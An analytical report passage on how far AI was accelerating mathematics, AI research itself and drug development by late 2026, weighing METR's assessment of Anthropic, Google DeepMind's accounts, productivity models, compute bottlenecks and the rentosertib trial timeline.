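The conjecture is that unless such a polynomial is almost constant, at least one bit has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter.

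Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, built its own research system around an unreleased Anthropic model. On the third day of its run, the system had a complete proof that some bit always has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the degree. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the original result twice while working on them.

PSI's staff chose the problem, and their account doesn't describe any mathematical help during the run. The proof built on published ideas by several mathematicians, as most human proofs do. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed compared with the model. He also thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years. Four researchers from Stanford had proved a special case only that August.

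### The Cohen-Lenstra case

Every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but this is not true in some larger number systems. In a system that includes the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure how badly unique factorisation fails with an object called the class group.

In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what these groups look like on average. For number systems built from the square root of a negative number, they predicted that the class group contains, on average, exactly 2 elements x for which x⁵ = 1, counting 1 itself. They predicted the same average with any odd prime in place of 5. Mathematicians had known since 1971 that this holds for 3, but for 5 nobody had shown even that the average stays below some fixed limit.

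Cogentic, running on an internal version of Google's Gemini 4, first proved that the average grows at most very slowly, and then that it has a limit. Google DeepMind's team pushed it to look for the exact value, and it eventually proved that the average is 2. One of the main ideas was to introduce a second element, y = x², which splits the condition x⁵ = 1 into two shorter ones, x·x = y and y·y·x = 1. Each relates only three elements, like x·x·x = 1 in the case that mathematicians had already solved.

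Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) identifies the human collaborator as Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and DeepMind who did his doctorate under Lenstra. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says the system made the discoveries under Pagano's guidance. But Pagano didn't supply the central idea. According to 新智元, he identified it only after Cogentic had finished the proof. He then generalised it to all odd primes and gave it back to the agents, which used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, a further result about the case of 3 and a better bound for 7.

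This result had the most human involvement of the three, much of it after the main proof. But a week earlier, Google had released six papers that Cogentic wrote from the problem statements alone, including one on factoring large integers, according to *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026). It is unclear whether Cogentic could have reached the exact value of 2 without Pagano and his colleagues.

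### How many problems AI has solved

By early December 2026, AI systems and people with heavy AI help had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, as djbinder writes. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks open problems by importance, as judged by language models comparing them in pairs. OpenAI's October batch alone included results on 90 of the 500.

Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's batch, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a computer can try so many.

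A list of successes doesn't show how often a system fails, but for OpenAI's batch the number of attempts is also known. OpenAI's model produced results for 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of those results as full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. That is not a low score, since people had failed to solve any of them. The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99 per cent of current questions by the end of the year, but in October OpenAI's model was well short of that.

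Some of the results contained mistakes, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14. More than half of the papers in the batch, including the three it withdrew, had no Lean version.

### What changed in the autumn

Earlier in 2026, it was hard to see any effect of AI on research as a whole. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined 20 years of records from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, along with the full text of about 70,000 of those papers. By June, the number of papers had risen sharply in the AI category but only a little elsewhere. Papers didn't contain more theorems than before. Researchers put their names on more papers, mostly because teams had grown.

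Brand also had language models check 4,800 proofs. The error rate was, if anything, higher in 2025 than in earlier years, and some of the errors were simple algebra. Errors that AI can catch should have become less common if mathematicians had been using it to check their work before posting, so the result suggests that many weren't, even though it could already have helped them.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August 2026, looked for sudden changes in the rate of discovery. It found the clearest one in software security, where researchers were reporting many more vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use:

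| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

These totals somewhat overstate the change, because the number of severe flaws and the number that attackers used both increased less. Companies had also started spending a lot of money on looking for flaws.

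METR found a likely but smaller acceleration in mathematics. arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, doubled between January and July, too late to affect most of Brand's data. But AI had helped solve only three entries that year on five well-known lists of open problems.

METR also tracked seven long-running efforts to improve a number, such as the strength of a chess program, and none had clearly sped up. This was surprising because improvements in such numbers are easy to check. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping some discoveries to themselves, or may have spent less on this kind of work.

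One of the seven numbers was the matrix multiplication exponent. After 2010, people lowered it six times, by a total of 0.0024. In October, OpenAI's model lowered it by another 0.12, about 50 times as much. METR's conclusion about mathematics is therefore out of date. Its conclusion about the other six numbers may still hold, since those depend on making software run better, and a proof about matrices is weak evidence of the ability to do that.

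The autumn results came from a few companies with unreleased models, so Brand could still be right that most researchers had gained little from AI. Capability had jumped, but deployment had lagged behind. Slow deployment matters less in mathematics than in office work, because a company can solve a famous problem without any mathematician adopting its tools.

### Posing problems and building theories

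All three results answered questions that people had already asked, and asking them was sometimes a large part of the work. Aaronson and Ambainis had to notice that a statement about polynomials would answer a question about quantum computers, and then prove the connection. Even collecting old questions takes judgement. Paul Erdős often stated his problems ambiguously, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

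AI systems may be able to do this too. Companies have mostly given them existing problems, because everyone can recognise a solution to a famous problem. So the autumn results provide little evidence either way about this part of the work, which depends on research taste.

Building a theory means finding concepts that help with many problems. AI is good at using such concepts in new places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He found the trick, and two papers that had developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative.

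AI systems also invent new mathematical objects. OpenAI's October batch included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to which many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof depends on a new kind of code that Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, found completely bizarre. Nobody knows yet whether the code will be useful for anything else. In the Cohen-Lenstra case, Pagano turned a single proof into a general method, with help from a second AI system.

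### Understanding the proofs

Lean had confirmed the Unique Games proof before almost anyone understood it. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes messages that his wife, Moshkovitz, sent on the night of the release. She thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help and its citations were often irrelevant. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and Astra pieced together the answer from claims throughout the paper.

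People have understood other results faster. Within three weeks of OpenAI's October release, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka wrote an explanation of the faster way to multiply matrices, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), and other mathematicians proved the same bound in new ways. The Stanford group that had worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture helped write an exposition of its proof within weeks. But such experts are scarce, and a few hundred results came out on a single day.

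Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argues that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do many new things, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics, but not for someone who is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

Mathematicians disagree about what this will do to their profession. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", though Aaronson points out that its members speak only for themselves. Tim Santens, a mathematician whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts, expects that mathematics research will have to change massively. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz describes one possible future as "heavenly" for people with creative ideas, which AI could help them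 check and carry out. It is less clear how beginners would learn to develop such ideas. Doctoral students often start with a small, well-defined problem from their supervisor, and a model may now be able to solve it for a few hundred dollars.

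## Research on AI itself

Like mathematics, AI research is done almost entirely on computers. But an AI researcher usually has to test an idea by training a model, which takes time on expensive chips. AI systems that help people build better AI systems could help them build the next ones even faster, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This is why Aschenbrenner argued that AI only needs to automate AI research. By late 2026, there was evidence from inside AI companies about how far this process had gone.

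### The tasks in AI research

The O\*NET database describes AI research too broadly to track its automation. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty narrower tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category "Run", for example, includes monitoring a training run and fixing problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users.

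Epoch AI's researchers rated how far current AI systems automate each task:

| Rating | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
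| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Only a rating of 5 means full automation. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which they call quite subjective. They divided tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding whether a training method is worth trying at a larger scale, especially finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

AI companies' own accounts suggest that AI is better at programming than at making research decisions. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from its model Mythos Preview was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR found that by October AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". That rules out a score of 5 on Epoch AI's scale for the most important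 tasks.

A high average rating would not necessarily mean fast research. Suppose a project consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI does nine instantly but can't help with the tenth. The average rating is 4.5, but the project goes only ten times as fast. Some tasks may also disappear without anyone automating them. Epoch AI's example is the memo summarising a project's main results, which AI systems might not need if they can share their findings in other ways.

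### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

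METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

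The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score. Other analyses, such as those with different assumptions about how hard the tests' questions are, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

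Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate, could explain the results from the released models alone. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend.

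METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though that number is a guess. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now try far more of them.

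Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

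METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and in May it had publicly criticised the company's evidence on the same subject. Both are reasons to take its judgement seriously. But METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. The public evidence supports some acceleration, but not a precise amount, and there is little besides METR's judgement to support the estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of it.

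The exact amount matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In the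 documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it might "imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

### Another explanation for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration. The best models' scores on the Epoch index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained with much more reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that change to AI agents, which were still poor. The rise came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. The simplest explanation might be that Anthropic benefited from the new training method a year later.

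METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a better method could speed up progress without any change in how fast compute grows. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 is consistent with this. The newer unreleased models suggest that the faster rate has lasted, but nostalgebraist also expects it to last, so they don't settle the question either.

Later data would be better evidence. The rate should rise again as AI assistants improve if AI assistance is the main cause, but stay about where it is if the main cause is the new training method. If AI assistance is the cause, companies that adopted reasoning models earlier should also be speeding up now, since they have strong programming agents too.

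### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's evidence from October supports nostalgebraist's view. The safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

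Seven weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems were helping researchers design models, adjust settings, produce training data and find faults. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process runs without people.

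These accounts can both be true. The October report appeared with the first of the four models, so it couldn't cover the three that followed. Kavukcuoglu was also talking partly about how often Google releases models, which can increase without the models improving any faster. AI could even be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old pace, if improvements are getting harder to find and progress would have slowed without AI.

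The October report is better evidence on speed than the interview because it refers to a measured trend. Google may also be getting less from AI than Anthropic is. But if nostalgebraist is right, the difference between the two companies may have little to do with AI assistance.

### Why self-reported uplift misleads

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The clearest evidence comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each item on their to-do lists. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but items took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

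A second trial, with later AI systems, was less conclusive. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time needed for tasks by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. The true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI had become harder to include. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a trial of this kind has to forbid it half the time. Such trials are the most reliable way to measure AI's benefit, but they become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

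Surveys don't have that problem, but they depend on people's estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically said that AI tools had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's staff, for example, have used it to build an interactive chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. A person might make such a chart 20 times as fast with AI and still gain little, because it was never worth making by hand. The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of METR's first trial, which found that it slowed developers down.

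A survey can also make AI look less capable than it is. In February 2026 Anthropic used a survey of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because its sample was small, its answer options too coarse and its questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests. It added that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate all of it, which Anthropic's argument had overlooked.

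Anthropic's staff later reported much larger gains. In March 2026 they typically reported getting four times as much done. By October, in informal polls on the company's messaging service, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic should be just as happy to have no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

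### From eight times the code to research output

In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eightfold code output implies for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of time. If M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that people used to spend on it, uplift is:

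U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. One might expect a lower elasticity to give a much lower uplift, since a researcher with endless code still has to think. But researchers can also change how they spend their time, and this keeps Kwa's result almost constant:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
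|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, code soon stops being the scarce input, so researchers spend less time on it. To produce eight times as much code in that reduced time, they would have needed AI to make coding 23 times as fast, which would leave them plenty of time for everything else. At an elasticity of 2, extra code remains valuable and researchers spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same increase.

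The result is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend on code. The simplest model gives an uplift of about 1.9 if that share was 30 per cent instead of 50, and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

A larger problem is that a line of code may represent less output than it used to. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per item when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate from that trial is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If that is true at Anthropic, real output has risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold. This correction reduces uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code.

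Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so the later rise probably reflects more work rather than just longer programs. He also considers that people may write code because it has become fun, or because barely useful programs now take almost no effort to write. One reader of Kwa's post described a similar effect. AI let them test more product ideas more quickly, but they found good ones about as often as before.

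Kwa's best estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from programming agents alone, though some of his colleagues disagree. If AI also made all other research work 1.3 times as productive, the figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

### How much uplift a doubling would take

Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than making researchers twice as productive. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, and partly because researchers find algorithms that use compute better. AI assistance mainly speeds up the improvement in algorithms. If each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

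Researchers also need compute for experiments. In the simple model that Kwa used, if labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying labour by L multiplies the rate at which algorithms improve by only √L. Tripling that rate therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the earlier steps and gives a range of roughly 4 to 9.

The same reasoning can turn METR's various estimates into the uplift that each would require, assuming that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration:

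| Measured rate of progress | Rate with AI's share only | Rate at which algorithms improve | Uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6.0 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 16 |

Kwa's figures of 2.5 to 2.8, from the code data, almost exactly match the second row, which is the lowest of METR's main results and includes all developers' models. Uplift would have had to more than double between the second quarter and October to reach the third row. That is possible, because Anthropic's internal models improved, but it would be a remarkable change in a few months.

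Cotra thinks the current uplift may be even higher, around tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls, but the polls are weak support because people's estimates have been far from measured results. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help far more than having ten times as many staff, since people in a large team have to coordinate.

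### The compute bottleneck

However fast researchers become, they still have to run their experiments. Suppose a team spends two days programming an experiment and one day running it before starting the next. It finishes one experiment every three days. If agents reduce the programming time to almost nothing, it finishes about one a day. To go any faster, the team needs more chips or smaller experiments. O'Shei (2026) makes this argument about METR's result in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, and adds that power, clean data and the checking of results also limit a team that can write code in hours instead of days.

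How serious this bottleneck is depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance by thinking harder about which experiment to run. With equal weights on labour L and compute C, the production function from earlier becomes:

Y = [½L^r + ½C^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ = 0.7, then r = −3/7. As L grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero, and with compute held at 1, output approaches:

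Y = (½)^(−7/3) = 2^(7/3) ≈ 5

In that case, unlimited researchers working on today's chips could produce only about five times today's output. Other elasticities give very different limits:

| Amount of research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 512 | No limit |

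Cotra's calculation uses the last column. If the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve 2.44 times as fast, so faster researchers alone couldn't explain METR's central result. The other three columns differ little up to a tenfold increase in labour. Data from the first doubling of progress therefore can't show whether AI research has a limit of 5, a limit of 512, or no limit.

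Kwa found that his results hold at almost any elasticity of substitution between code and a researcher's other work. This doesn't show whether a researcher can replace compute with thought.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

The fivefold limit applies only while compute stays fixed, because in the formula the limit rises in proportion to compute. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which would raise the limit from 5 to 15 times today's output after one year and to 45 times after two. A shortage of compute would then hold back the sudden jump that some people expect from automated research, but research output could keep growing as fast as compute.

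Kwa makes a similar point using a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed. If compute also grew eightfold over two years, research would go about five times as fast, with a factor of 2 coming from the labour uplift and about 2.5 from hardware that companies were going to buy anyway. Models might not improve five times as fast, because later improvements may take more research than earlier ones.

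AI systems might also get more out of each experiment. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert. If it were that efficient in all AI research, that would be like having 2.3 times as much compute, and the limit of 5 would rise to about 12. But feedback in that test was unusually quick and clear. At an AI company, some of the most important questions are whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones, and answering them can require a large training run.

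*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is direct evidence from a company where researchers already program much faster than they used to, so it should count for more than a formula with a guessed elasticity. However, it covers only a year, and the material Anthropic removed includes the details of the bottlenecks.

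More compute doesn't fully solve the problem that ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and that hiring and new chips used to increase research by 50 per cent a year, enough for one doubling a year. To keep up two doublings a year, research has to grow 2.25-fold each year, so AI must increase it by a further 50 per cent annually on top of what hiring and new chips provide. If AI assistance stopped improving, progress would gradually slow again, even though researchers would still be much more productive than without it.

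## Experimental science

Research that depends on physical materials, patients or time is the hardest case for premise 4, the claim that research is computer-based work. An AI company that is short of computing power can buy more chips, but a laboratory can't buy a way to make cells divide faster, and a doctor who wants to know whether a drug still helps after a year has to wait a year. Drug development is a good example because companies publish dates for many of the stages.

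### One drug, from target to approval

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine has developed a drug for it called rentosertib. The company's *AI Meets IPF* calls rentosertib the first drug in clinical trials for which AI both found the target (the protein the drug acts on) and designed the molecule.

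Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe the early work:

1. A program called PandaOmics looked for targets. It combined measurements from patients' tissue with text from papers, grant applications and clinical trials, and ranked a protein called TNIK first.
2. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that should fit into a pocket in TNIK.
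3. Chemists made the most promising molecules and tested them. The first good ones bound tightly to TNIK, but they hardly dissolved, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast.
4. The team revised the design until one molecule avoided these faults, then tested it on cells, mice and rats.

Only the first two steps are done entirely on computers. All four together took about 18 months and cost $1.8 million, and Insilico Medicine made and tested fewer than 80 molecules. This stage usually takes two and a half to four years, according to the company's July 2026 announcement of the final trial (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

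The rest of the project takes much longer. The table's past dates come from Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and Kyodo News PR Wire, and the company's plan up to 2030 comes from Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

| Stage | Dates | Months | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | Computer and laboratory |
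| Safety studies before the first human dose | to November 2021 | 9 | Laboratory and animals |
| Trials in healthy volunteers, preparing Phase IIa | to April 2023 | 17 | Mostly clinics |
| Phase IIa: 71 patients | to August 2024 | 16 | Hospitals |
| Analysis, preparing Phase III | to September 2026 | 25 | Mixed |
| Phase III: enrolling 320 patients | to November 2028 | 26 | Hospitals |
| Last patient's year of treatment, first results | to December 2029 | 13 | Hospitals, then computer |
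| Writing the application for approval | to March 2030 | 3 | Computer |
| Regulator's review | to September 2030 | 6 | Mostly computer |

The whole project would take 133 months, or just over 11 years. Insilico announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) that the first Phase III patient had received the drug on 9 September. In the same announcement, the lead investigator estimated that approval will take three to four years if things go well, which fits the plan. Insilico had already shortened the timeline by skipping Phase IIb, a larger mid-stage trial, in China (Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*). Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work until there is a drug candidate, but that development then moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

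The earlier trial shows why the company can't also skip Phase III. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. The difference of about 119 ml would matter to patients, but the groups had only 18 and 17 people, and the margins of error were 87.5 and 95.9 ml. The margin for the difference is roughly √(87.5² + 95.9²), or 130 ml, which is larger than the difference, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

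### If the computer work took no time

The bottleneck formula used earlier for office jobs, 1/(1 − s), also applies to a project, where s is the share of total time that AI reduces to zero. Nobody has published how much of the first 18 months was computer work, so the table below generously counts all 18 months as computer work. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| What changes | Months left | Speed-up |
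|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and candidate takes no time | 115 | 1.16 |
| Preparing Phase III, writing the application and reviewing it take no time | 81 | 1.6 |
| The drug is twice as effective | 62 | 2.2 |

The second row is also generous, because the two years before Phase III were presumably spent partly on making enough of the drug and raising money, which faster thinking would shorten only a little. The third row depends on how many patients the trial needs. That number falls with the square of the effect the trial is designed to detect, so a trial of a drug that worked twice as well would need 80 patients instead of 320, and enrolling them at the same pace would take six and a half months instead of 26.

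Even with all three changes, the project would take more than five years. A tenfold speed-up would leave 13 months for the whole project, and the Phase III patients have to take the drug for 12 months.

AI's gains so far are about the size shown in the first row. Finding the candidate took 18 months instead of the usual two and a half to four years. That saved 12 to 30 months, which is worthwhile for a disease that kills this quickly, and made the whole project 9 to 23 per cent faster.

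### Systems that propose experiments

Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on the company's Gemini models, is more general than Insilico's programs, which do particular jobs within drug discovery. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) explains that some agents propose hypotheses based on published research and others criticise them. A ranking agent then runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and raising or lowering their scores, as in chess ratings. Another agent combines and improves the winners, and the researcher who asked the question gets the final proposal.

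Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested some of its proposals in the laboratory:

| Question | What people did before the test | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|
| Which approved drugs might treat a type of leukaemia? | Oncologists picked 5 of Co-Scientist's 30 suggestions | 3 of 5 worked on leukaemia cells |
| Which drugs that nobody had tried against it might work? | Experts picked 3 suggestions | 1 of 3 worked |
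| What might reduce scarring of the liver? | Experts picked 3 hypotheses | 2 of 3 drugs reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| How does a certain kind of DNA spread between species of bacteria? | Researchers posed a question they had already answered but not published | Co-Scientist's top answer matched theirs |

Six of the 11 drugs worked, although experts had chosen which suggestions to test. Gottweis and colleagues report no comparison with drugs that oncologists picked without the system, so it is unclear how much Co-Scientist contributed to the success. The bacteria result is impressive because the system took two days to reach a conclusion that had required a long series of experiments. But somebody had already found a question with a good answer, and the human team's experiments showed that the answer was right.

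KIRA6, the drug that nobody had tried before, also worked less well than a simple count suggests. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, far below the 180 nanomolar needed to halve the growth of non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to treat them would harm healthy cells first.

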